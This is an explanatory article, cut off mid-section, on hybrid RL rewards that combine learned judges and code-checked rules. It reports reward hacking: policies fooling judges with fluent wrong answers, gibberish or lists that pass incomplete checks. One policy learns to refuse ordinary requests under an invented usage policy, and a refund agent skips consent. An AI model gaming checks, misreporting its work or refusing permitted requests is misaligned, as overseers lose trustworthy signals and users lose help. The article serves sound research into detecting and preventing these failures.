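# Hybrid rewards for language agents: combining learned judges with hand-written rules, and when the rules should win

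## What is a hybrid reward, and why mix learned and hand-written terms?

A hybrid reward is a training signal for a language model that combines a score from another trained model with a score from rules written by people. Developers use hybrid rewards in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model generates answers, each answer is scored, and the model learns to produce answers like those that scored higher. The learned score usually covers qualities that are hard to define, such as whether a reply to a customer was helpful, while the written rules cover format, safety or procedure. The combination matters most for language agents, which are models that can call tools to take actions, such as issuing a refund, as well as write text.

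### From prompt to advantage

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next output. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) defines the state as the prompt plus everything the model has generated so far, and the action as the choice of the next token. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. For a chatbot, it may be a single answer; for an agent, it also includes the tool calls. A reward function assigns the rollout a number, and training adjusts the model's parameters to increase the expected reward.

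The raw number is a poor guide to what should change. A reward of 0.7 is good news on a hard prompt and bad news on an easy one. Training algorithms therefore work with the advantage, which is how much better a rollout did than some baseline. As Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, recount, the earlier standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), got its baseline from a second neural network that learned to predict rewards. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the second network. It samples several rollouts of the same prompt and takes their average as the baseline. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the advantage of rollout *i* in a group of *G* rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ as

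$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

that is, the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update then makes the tokens of a rollout with a positive advantage more likely and those of a rollout with a negative advantage less likely, within limits on how far the model may move in one step. DeepSeek used groups of 16. Some versions differ in detail: *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), on a later model from the same company, subtracts the mean and leaves out the division. In both versions the whole rollout gets a single advantage, so a superb reply and a skipped safety step inside the same rollout rise or fall together.

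Suppose an agent handles refunds for a shop that requires the customer's explicit consent before a refund is issued. The policy produces four rollouts for one complaint. A learned scorer gives each a quality score *q* between 0 and 1, and a flag *v* is 1 if the agent broke the consent rule.

| Rollout | What happened | *q* | *v* | Advantage from *q* alone | Advantage from the rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
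| A | Good service | 0.80 | 0 | +0.65 | +0.58 |
| B | Mediocre service | 0.50 | 0 | −0.39 | +0.58 |
| C | Excellent reply, consent skipped | 0.95 | 1 | +1.17 | −1.73 |
| D | Immediate refusal | 0.20 | 0 | −1.43 | +0.58 |

The four quality scores have a mean of 0.6125 and a standard deviation of 0.288, which gives C its +1.17. Training on the learned score alone therefore reinforces C most strongly, even though C is the only rollout that broke the rule. Training on the rule alone, with a reward of 1 for compliance and 0 for a violation, teaches the policy to avoid C, but it rewards refusing every customer as much as serving them well.

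If a violation subtracts a full point from *q*, the rewards become 0.8, 0.5, −0.05 and 0.2, and the advantages become +1.37, +0.43, −1.29 and −0.51. The order is now A, B, D, C, which the shop could accept. But this order depends on the size of the deduction. If a violation subtracts only 0.1, C still comes first, at 0.85.

### Where the learned score comes from

A reward model is a neural network, usually a language model with an extra output layer, that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Developers typically train it on pairs of answers labelled to show which is better. For the helpfulness model in *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers had an earlier DeepSeek model compare each pair four times, randomly changing the order of the answers, and kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear margin. They trained a separate safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe.

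An LLM judge needs no training of its own. A developer gives an existing language model the prompt and the answer and asks for a score, say from 1 to 10. Both devices are learned judges because a trained network produces the verdict, and nobody can tell from the network's parameters why an answer scored 0.8 rather than 0.6.

Rubrics are an attempt to open that up. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria, written in natural language, which a grader can check independently of one another. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such lists into a reward by taking a weighted average:

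$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if an LLM judge finds that the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. Another LLM wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, using a reference answer. The team also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score. A model trained that way scored 35.9% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. A model trained on 1-to-10 scores from a judge with neither the rubric nor the reference answer scored 23.9%. When the judge saw the reference answer but not the rubric, which is a fairer comparison, the model scored 31.7%. The explicit criteria therefore seem to help, though much of the gain comes from knowing what a good answer contains.

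### "Rule-based" means two different things

A code-checked rule is a condition that a program tests, such as whether the number in the box equals the known answer, or whether the log contains a consent record earlier than the refund call. The program always returns the same result for the same input. The "rule-based" reward model in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) works this way. It matches mathematical answers in a fixed format and runs submitted code against test cases.

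The "rule-based reward model" in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) works differently. People wrote the rule, but a copy of GPT-4 decided whether a reply met it. The model read a rubric and sorted each reply into one of several classes, such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, or disallowed content. This is an LLM-graded rule, an explicit condition checked by a learned model. Papers use "rule-based" in both senses and rarely note the difference. *AutoRule* (2025), for instance, presents OpenAI's safety rules and DeepSeek's answer matching as examples of one growing strategy.

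How far to trust *v* depends on whether a program or an LLM computes it. Suppose a customer types "fine, go ahead" but never presses the consent button. A program that checks for the button press will flag a violation. The flag may be wrong, but it is predictable, and an engineer who reads the condition can see why it was raised. An LLM that reads the transcript may understand the customer, but it may also accept "okay" as consent to something the agent never mentioned, and a policy in training can drift towards phrasing the LLM misreads. Writing the rule down does not prevent these errors. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), graders of different sizes judged written propositions correctly from 44% to 94% of the time. *Autorubric* (2026), which describes a software framework for rubric grading, states in a footnote that rubric rewards are interpretable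 but that no program can verify them deterministically.

Some systems combine an LLM and a program in a single check. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) have an LLM extract a value from the answer, such as a time or an option letter, and a program compare it with a target the LLM never saw. An LLM judge handles the criteria that no program can check. The team tested this on 1,000 deliberately defective answers and measured how often the verifier passed something it should have failed. Without the program, this false-positive rate rose from 11.5% to 15.1% on answers that never stated a final choice, and from 18.0% to 21.2% on answers built to fool the grader.

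So code helps somewhat, but 18% is a high failure rate for a system with a deterministic check in it. On the answers built to fool the grader, the criteria that used a program had a false-positive rate of 21.4%, compared with 13.7% for the criteria left to the LLM's judgement. These are different criteria, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that a check in code can still give the wrong result when an LLM supplies the wrong value. A rule is as reliable as people expect code to be only if code also extracts the value.

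### From Sparrow to rubrics

Hybrid rewards are older than the current reasoning models. DeepMind used one in 2022 to train Sparrow, a dialogue agent that answered questions with evidence from the web. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules, including a ban on financial advice, and paid people to talk the agent into breaking them. They used those conversations to train a rule model that estimated the probability of a violation, and they trained a separate preference model on which replies people liked. The reward was the sum of the two scores, each rescaled because their ranges differed, plus programmed terms for validity and conciseness.

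The team also trained a version on the preference score alone. People liked its answers much better than the untrained baseline's, but it broke the rules more often. Adding the rule score reduced violations, and people still clearly preferred the agent to the baseline. This matches the refund example, where C wins until the rule is scored separately.

In 2023, OpenAI's classifier for GPT-4 used a prompt in place of the thousands of human rule judgements that Sparrow had needed. Reasoning models then led the field to rely more on rewards computed by code. For its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, DeepSeek used only an accuracy check and a format check, equally weighted. The developers refused to use neural reward models for reasoning because they had seen large training runs lead to reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. R1-Zero's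 score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and nothing in its reward covered ordinary writing. So the last training stage in *DeepSeek-R1* used a hybrid reward that combined code-checked rules for mathematics, coding and logic, learned reward models for general requests, and a term for the share of words in the right language. The developers used the preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps because they had found that more steps could bring back reward hacking. Over this stage, the score on ArenaHard, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 75.6 to 92.3, while the AIME score barely changed (78.1 to 79.8). The ArenaHard gain probably makes the method look better than it is, because an LLM grades the test and DeepSeek had collected its helpfulness comparisons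 using ArenaHard's prompt format.

Rubrics then came to be used for many of the tasks that code could not score. *DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks and gives every general prompt its own rubric, which a generative reward model (an LLM that reasons in writing before it scores) applies. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company has fully replaced the older single-number reward models with rubric-guided judging. DeepSeek also now trains specialist models separately, each with its own reward signals, and distils more than ten of them into one, whereas it previously trained on all the rewards together in one stage.

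DeepSeek has mostly used rules and learned judges on different prompts, such as a rule for a mathematics problem and a judge for a poem request. Combining them is harder for the refund agent, because the judge and the rule score the same rollout and their scores conflict.

### Rules alone, judges alone, or both

When a program can recognise the right answer, rules alone have clear advantages. They take little compute, anyone can inspect them, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says they resist manipulation. R1-Zero shows how much a model can learn from two simple checks. A developer with a narrow task can also keep adding rules, such as requiring that the refund amount match the order or that a refusal cite a clause. But somebody has to think of each rule in advance. Even for plain factual questions, *SearchArt* (2026), a paper on training agents to search the web, says its rules cannot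 tell whether an answer is correct when it is paraphrased, uses an alternative name or is in another language. Nobody has yet written a list of conditions that separates an excellent apology from an adequate one, and *DeepSeek-R1* says that reliable rewards for writing are hard to construct.

There is a reasonable case for using a judge alone. If the consent rule is an essential criterion in the rubric, the judge can check it too, and there is no second term to calibrate. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results when the judge weighed the criteria itself, and they describe hand-set weighted sums as sometimes brittle. Judges can also be more accurate than rules on tasks that seem suited to rules. In *Adaptive Deep Reasoning* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter LLM checked answers containing complex formulas more accurately than rules did. Judges are not always prohibitively expensive,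 either. The judge in *Autorubric*'s small training experiment cost about $12 for 50 steps.

However, training is a search for a high score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the policy learns to pass the rubric as the training-time judge applies it, which may not fulfil the rubric's aim. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) identifies the same weakness, a strong dependency on the verifier's quality. An occasional misjudgement of tone does little harm, but every misjudgement of consent rewards the agent for a refund that nobody agreed to.

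Mixing lets a developer use each kind of scorer where its errors do the least harm. In *SearchArt*, a rule checks each answer first, and an LLM judge is used only when the rule is inconclusive. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, combines the two within a single task. A program checks, for example, whether the agent took an unsafe action after the user had said no, while a judge rates communication style and fit with the user's preferences. The final score is $\lambda S_{\text{rule}} + (1-\lambda) S_{\text{llm}}$, with λ set per task.

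There is modest direct evidence that mixing beats rules alone. Yu and colleagues trained the same vision-language model (one that reads images as well as text) with rules alone and with a mixed reward on each of three datasets. The mixed reward raised the average over 15 benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. For each run they reported the checkpoint that did best on those same benchmarks, which inflates both methods' scores, and they trained no judge-only version for comparison. The benchmarks cover mathematics, charts and documents, but none tests whether an agent follows a procedure when breaking it would please the customer.

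Mixing also means someone must decide how much each score counts relative to the other, a problem that neither pure design has in this form. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), on agents that write long research reports, weights the rubric score at 0.5, format at 0.2, citations at 0.2 and use of search at 0.1. Suppose every term runs from 0 to 1 and two reports get full marks except where noted. A report with perfect content and a completely broken format earns 0.8, while a correctly formatted report with middling content (0.5 on the rubric) earns 0.75. That trade is reasonable for a research report, but if the format term were replaced with one for obtaining consent, the refund agent would learn to skip consent whenever its reply was good enough.

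## How does a learned judge fail when a policy is trained against it?

A learned judge that misreads one transcript in fifty is decent for measuring an agent but much worse for training one. In measurement the error rate stays at 2%, because the agent's behavior doesn't depend on the judge's scores. Training makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those the judge scores too high, so the share of misread transcripts grows. This requires no understanding of the judge on the policy's part. The policy only has to produce a misjudged output occasionally for training to reinforce it.

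GRPO reinforces a judge's false passes most strongly on hard tasks, where few attempts pass. Suppose the refund agent makes eight attempts at a difficult complaint, and the judge passes only one of them, wrongly. With one reward of 1 and seven of 0, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65. On an easy complaint where six of the eight attempts pass, a wrongly passed attempt gets only +0.58.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, with rewards from a fixed LLM judge that saw each solution but not the correct answer. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy started at 33% correct on held-out problems, and the judge accepted 57% of its answers. After 150 steps, the judge accepted 91% of its answers, but its accuracy had fallen to 25%. With a 1-billion-parameter judge from another model family,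 acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. The wrongly accepted answers were mostly fluent solutions with a mistaken set-up or an arithmetic error. As a control, Wang rewarded both policies for correct answers instead. The larger policy gained 5.4 points, and the smaller one showed no measurable gain but did not collapse, so the collapse came from the judge.

### A curve known since 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect when the usual judge was a reward model trained on human preferences. They needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so a large reward model stood in for the people. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, smaller reward models learned from the labels, and a policy trained against the smaller models. The smaller model's score kept rising. The gold score rose, peaked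 and then fell, following

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from where they started, and α and β are fitted constants. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Reward model size hardly affected α, but larger reward models had a smaller β, so the policy could move further before quality declined. More preference data also helped, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study found no explicit law for this effect. Penalizing KL divergence, a common precaution, had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

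The fall in the gold score suggests that the judge's errors have a pattern that training can follow. If the judge's score were true quality plus independent random noise, then under simple assumptions a higher score would still mean higher quality, though the gain in quality would be smaller than the gain in score.

### Rubrics with a weak judge and a strong one

Rubrics might make this less likely, since a judge that checks separate criteria has less room for vague approval. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* is the most direct test. Its researchers, at the data company Scale AI, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. They ran each training twice, changing only the judge, with GPT-4o-mini as the weak, cheap judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong, expensive one. A reference panel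 of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers on the same rubrics but supplied no reward.

Every 25 steps, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint and computed the share, by rubric weight, that all three panel members rejected. Looking only at new credits isolates what the policy is currently learning, and requiring a unanimous rejection keeps the estimate conservative.

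| Training judge | Domain | Agreement with the panel's majority before training | New credits the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training score climbed steeply while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, which involved neither the judge nor the panel, the weak-judge medical model peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The strong-judge model was still improving at its last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

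The team also sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by cause. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In another 35%, the judge credited something the answer didn't say, and in the rest it gave credit for matching the topic rather than the claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. The partial matches are the worrying ones for the refund agent, because it may earn credit for "states the amount and obtains consent" by stating only the amount. This is a good reason to make consent a separate criterion.

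Each configuration ran only once, and the panel consists of language models, which may miss the same errors as the judges. But in *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same divergence with a different policy and a different reference judge. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then graded it on benchmarks outside the training data with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

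One remedy is to drop a random part of each rubric at every step, so that no criterion counts toward the reward every time. The judge scores all rollouts of a prompt on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the comparison within the group fair. With about half the criteria dropped, the average late-training score rose from 50.4% to 57.4% on science and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine. This requires no extra judge calls, so it seems worth doing, but it only reduces the decline, since the science score still fell 16 points from its peak.

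### A mixed verifier with an exposed half

Adding code checks to an LLM judge does not necessarily protect it. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Meta in which agents operate simulated phone apps. Its hybrid verifier uses code to check which tools the agent used, in what order and at what time, and whether exact fields such as an email's ID are right. An LLM compares free text, such as the body of a message. The verifier matched the human label on 98% of 450 hand-labelled attempts, compared with 72% for an LLM judge alone.

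An initial version failed when the team used it as a reward for reinforcement learning. It failed in search tasks, where the agent may read as much as it likes but should take only one action that changes anything, which is sending the answer. Code has little to check in these tasks, so the LLM judge almost entirely decides the result. The agent learned to fill its tool calls with increasingly complex code-like text, which overwhelmed the LLM and produced false passes. The team then added the same "style" check to every task and saw no further hacking in follow-up experiments.

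Froger and colleagues give no figures for the exploit or the repair, so this is only a useful anecdote. The style check is itself an LLM judgement, so the repair added a second question for a learned judge and needed no new code. The example also suggests checking, for each task in a hybrid reward, whether the code or the judge decides the verdict. The 98% is an average over tasks, and training will push the policy toward exploits on tasks where the code checks nothing.

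### Which flaws does training find?

A judge may have dozens of flaws, and a given training run exploits one or two. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, set out to predict which. Their idea is that a flaw matters only if the policy produces the relevant pattern and the judge accepts it. They call the product of the two rates the pattern's exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = \hat{p} \times \mathrm{FPR}$$

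where $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that show the pattern and FPR is the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it. Their training used 256 answers per step. A pattern that makes up 4% of answers and passes 60% of the time therefore collects about six rewards per step. One that passes 90% of the time but makes up only 0.3% of answers collects fewer than one.

The researchers tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, using 14 known patterns of answers that contain no real work. The policy rarely produced these patterns on its own (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the researchers planted each in its fine-tuning data at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0%. They rotated these doses across patterns to separate the effect of frequency from that of false-positive rate. The policy came to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first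 pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of those runs and was the most frequent in only two. In six runs with just two planted patterns, the researchers recorded their predictions before training, and all six were correct. Exploits appeared only on hard problems, as the advantage calculation would suggest.

This result is a problem for anyone who audits a judge by itself and patches the worst flaw. In two runs, the researchers blocked the pattern the judge accepted most readily, but the policy was exploiting a different one and continued to do so. In two others, they blocked the pattern the policy had been exploiting, which delayed exploitation by 10 or 20 training steps before the policy switched to another pattern.

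The method has substantial limits. Exposure predicts only the first exploit, and in several runs a pattern with a higher acceptance rate took over later. The method can rank only patterns that somebody has listed, and a larger policy may find others. Planting patterns also does not show how a policy comes to produce them.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, leave the policy alone and plant the flaw in the judge. In their testbed, CHERRL, the reward is

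$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha \, b$$

The first term is an ordinary rubric score. The second adds a bonus (α = 0.5 in the main runs) when another judge detects a chosen feature (*b* = 1) and nothing otherwise (*b* = 0). The features were particular words, warm closing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format. The team logs the two terms separately, so they can see when the reward stops tracking quality, which is normally invisible.

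The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions, with one feature at a time. Six of the eight combinations led to hacking, which began between steps 68 and 478. The timing depended on how the feature correlated with answer quality early in training. Warm phrases on health questions were about equally common in good and bad answers, and the policy was exploiting them by step 68. Self-praise was more common in worse answers, so training for quality initially discouraged it, and hacking began only after step 450 on both datasets. In the two combinations without hacking, the researchers suspect that the feature was too rare for the policy to discover, which fits the exposure account. Six onsets are little evidence for a general law, though, and their order does not match the theory perfectly.

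The model that had learned to praise itself scored 36.1 on HealthBench, below the untrained model's 42.8. A model trained without a planted flaw scored 47.4.

### Reading the logs

CHERRL can also be used to test detectors, because the onset of hacking is roughly known. Wang and colleagues built an LLM agent that reads the training logs (prompts, outputs, rubrics and the total score, but not its separate terms). The agent compares early outputs with late ones, forms a hypothesis about the shortcut, runs its own statistics and narrows down the step at which hacking began. Over the six hacked runs, its estimates were off by 120 steps in total, 82 of them from the run with the format feature, where hacking developed gradually. General-purpose coding agents with the same logs were off by 198 to 420 steps. A simpler monitor that examined sampled steps one at a time missed the hacking in three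 of the six runs, and showing it the score did not help.

The comparison covers only runs in which hacking occurred, so it gives no false-alarm rate. The agent also worked on finished logs and could compare earlier outputs with late ones, so detecting hacking during a live run is harder.

The Scale AI rubric study offers a signal for when to stop training that takes fewer resources to obtain. At each checkpoint, the team had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probability the same policy assigned to those answers without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In every run, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak judge's score kept rising until about the end of the run, so it never showed when to stop.

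### What a stronger judge fixes

A stronger judge makes fewer errors for the policy to exploit, and the gain can be large, as the Scale AI runs show. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, Wang found that judges better at telling right answers from wrong ones accepted fewer additional wrong answers by late training (a rank correlation of −0.69). Within each model family, the larger judge's false-positive rate rose less. But size was a poor predictor across families, where the false-positive rates of three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters rose by 37%, 67% and 85% of the maximum possible increase.

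A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set can also be misleading. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that learned verifiers for mathematics score higher than rules in static tests but are easier to hack in training. Lyu and colleagues compared a verifier with the model it was fine-tuned from. The verifier was more accurate (97.9% against 93.3%), but on hard problems policies exploited it in all three runs, compared with one of three for the original model. During training, a policy moves towards unusual answers, which a fixed test set of ordinary model answers does not cover.

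Longer training is another difficulty. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies for up to 1,200 steps against judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters that score without reasoning first. Larger judges delayed the hacking, but every policy was hacking its judge by the end, even when the judge had a rubric. Judges that reason before scoring only appeared to prevent this. Policies trained against them also scored ever higher with the reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B, but the best-scoring policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented usage policy and add a note approving of its own refusal. The reference judge rewarded this even after the team rewrote its instructions to target the trick. GPT-4.1 rewarded it too, preferring the policy's creative writing to a baseline model's about 90% of the time.

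GPT-OSS-120B is also the strong judge in the Scale AI study, where the share of wrong credits stayed flat. That result doesn't prove the judge is safe to train against, because Liu and colleagues saw scores rise sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps, and the HealthBench comparison ran for about 450. The evidence in this field comes largely from stronger models grading policies trained against weaker judges, so some hacking has probably gone uncounted.

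Another approach is to have a critic argue against each solution before the judge rules. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics with a weaker Gemini model as judge. In one version, the policy also played the critic. Without the critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined as the reward rose. With it, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up for many more steps. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%. However, the critic won nearly every exchange by writing at length, which the judge favoured, until the team limited the length of its critiques.

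None of this helps when the rubric itself is wrong. The Scale AI team asked the panel of three models to compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge with those of the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers were more complete (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and far less concise (−2.91). This is probably because about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% went to checking for errors or unwanted content. The team did not test this explanation by retraining with a rebalanced rubric. But a judge that applies such a rubric perfectly will still reward padding. Similarly, if a rubric lists an apology, an explanation and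 a quick resolution, a flawless judge will give full marks to the refund agent that never asked for consent.

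## How do hand-written rules fail?

A program that searches a log for a consent record gives the same verdict however charming the agent's reply was, so most of the tricks that fool a learned judge don't work on it. But rules in code still make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors, and many of the errors came from such rules. Srivastava and Aggarwal's survey, as Gupta and Joshi recount it, is therefore too optimistic when it presents code-checked rewards as effectively eliminating reward hacking on the grounds that a policy cannot trick a compiler.

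A rule that a refund agent must get the customer's consent can fail in three ways. The check gives a false negative if it fails a good rollout because the customer typed "fine, go ahead" instead of pressing the consent button. It gives a false positive if it accepts any consent record and passes a bad rollout because of one left over from last month's order. The rule can also be incomplete even when the check is accurate. For example, the customer may have pressed the button at the right time and for this order because the agent overstated the refund, and no rule required the agent to state the right amount. Loosening the check fixes a false negative and tightening it fixes a false positive, but an incomplete rule, like an incomplete rubric, needs rewriting.

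### Right answers in the wrong form

*From Accuracy to Robustness* tested three widely used answer-matching programs on problems from four mathematics datasets, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the truth. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct. But they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on one of the harder datasets. They can fail to match 90° with 0.5π, or 180 minutes with 3 hours. The programs rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, apparently because those models solve harder problems whose answers are harder to match. On general science questions, one of the programs accepted 47% of correct answers.

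Some hand-written rules fail because of ordinary software problems. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that tested four configurations of common mathematics verifiers on the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. In one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures.

A policy can often learn to avoid false negatives. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built an extreme case, an arithmetic verifier that rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and another learned to insert repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then got better at arithmetic, but later than they would have with a correct verifier. False negatives can also lower final performance. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review,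 a model trained with ordinary false negatives finished at 51.8, compared with 54.5 when the researchers repaired them. If a check rejects everything in some domain, the policy gets no signal there.

The refund agent can avoid the check's errors in a way that a mathematics model can't. If the check wrongly flags every customer who consents in writing, the policy may learn to direct customers to the button, which is harmless, but it may instead learn to refuse them, which would be harmful.

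### A model as second marker

The obvious fix is to have a language model check the answers that the program rejects. *From Accuracy to Robustness* tried this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On a fixed test set, the program and model together accepted about three percentage points more of the correct answers than the program alone, and more than 98% of the answers they accepted were still correct. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with the pair averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 when trained with the program alone, but training took 25.7% longer.

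The researchers then fine-tuned the second marker, which made it more accurate on the fixed test set. But after about 450 iterations of training the policy, the reward surged while GPT-4o judged fewer of the same policy's answers correct. The policy had learned to submit a lone "{" or a long run of gibberish, which the program correctly rejected but the fine-tuned model passed. The policy's best checkpoint scored 55.6, barely above the result with the program alone, and its accuracy later collapsed.

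In this design, an answer passes if either the program or the model accepts it. That reduces false negatives, but the system also accepts every wrong answer the model accepts, so the program's 99% precision offers no protection once the policy finds such an answer. Similarly, if the shop let a judge pass transcripts that fail the button check, the agent would only have to fool the judge.

The original second marker wasn't exploited during its training run, but that may have been luck. In a separate probe it accepted an empty symbol as the correct answer 23.6% of the time, and the researchers suspect that their policy was too weak to discover this. Another verifier, xVerify, was more reliable. It gives its verdict without first reasoning in writing, and in a training run its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Skipping the reasoning doesn't prevent hacking in general, because Liu and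 colleagues found that policies hacked every judge that scored without reasoning. However, those judges were grading open-ended answers, while xVerify compares each answer with a known one.

### Wrong programs that pass the tests

Rules that run code against tests tend to make the opposite error and accept incorrect code, because a few tests cannot catch every bug. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how this affects training, using an analysis plan fixed before the data existed. The tasks came from MBPP, a set of short programming problems with about three tests each, and a related project, MBPP+, supplied about 105 further tests per problem. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 problems, five times with the original tests as the reward and five times with the extra tests, and kept everything else the same. After 400 training steps, Zhang used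 the extra tests to score all the models on 292 held-out problems.

The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly affected what the model learned. On the held-out problems, the models trained on the stricter tests scored 0.20 points higher (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74), well within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. False positives did not grow as a share of rewarded programs during training. Runs of 800 steps with two other models showed no growth either, although only one comparison was sensitive enough to be informative.

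One reason the wrong programs did so little harm is that when a right and a wrong program from the same group both pass, they earn the same reward, so the advantage doesn't favour the wrong one. The wrong programs also seem to have had no trick in common. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, and on the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 verified wrong programs were different. Each weak test suite accepts mistakes specific to its problem, so learning to make them probably earns no reward on other problems.

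Zhang also reviewed all 2,821 false positives from the main experiment and found that only 47.6% contained real bugs. The others failed the extra tests for different reasons, such as a faulty test or a time limit. Stricter tests thus introduce new false negatives. Gupta and Joshi report a worse case, in which 61.9% of the tests an LLM wrote to repair a benchmark were defective.

The most useful result is an audit that takes little work. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count predicted quite well where training would later reward false positives (a rank correlation of 0.80). Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of those false positives. A shop could do much the same by sampling the refund agent before training and having someone read the transcripts that pass.

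All this holds for small models and short problems, but longer tasks offer more to exploit. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated attacker that, given several attempts, found a known-wrong patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. The tests would therefore accept some wrong patches, but no study has yet shown how often a policy in training would find them.

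### An accurate check of an incomplete rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a general rule to tell them apart, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A program tested whether the submitted rule labelled every train correctly. Some models instead submitted a list of the trains and their directions (train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east, and so on), which passes the test because it labels every train correctly.

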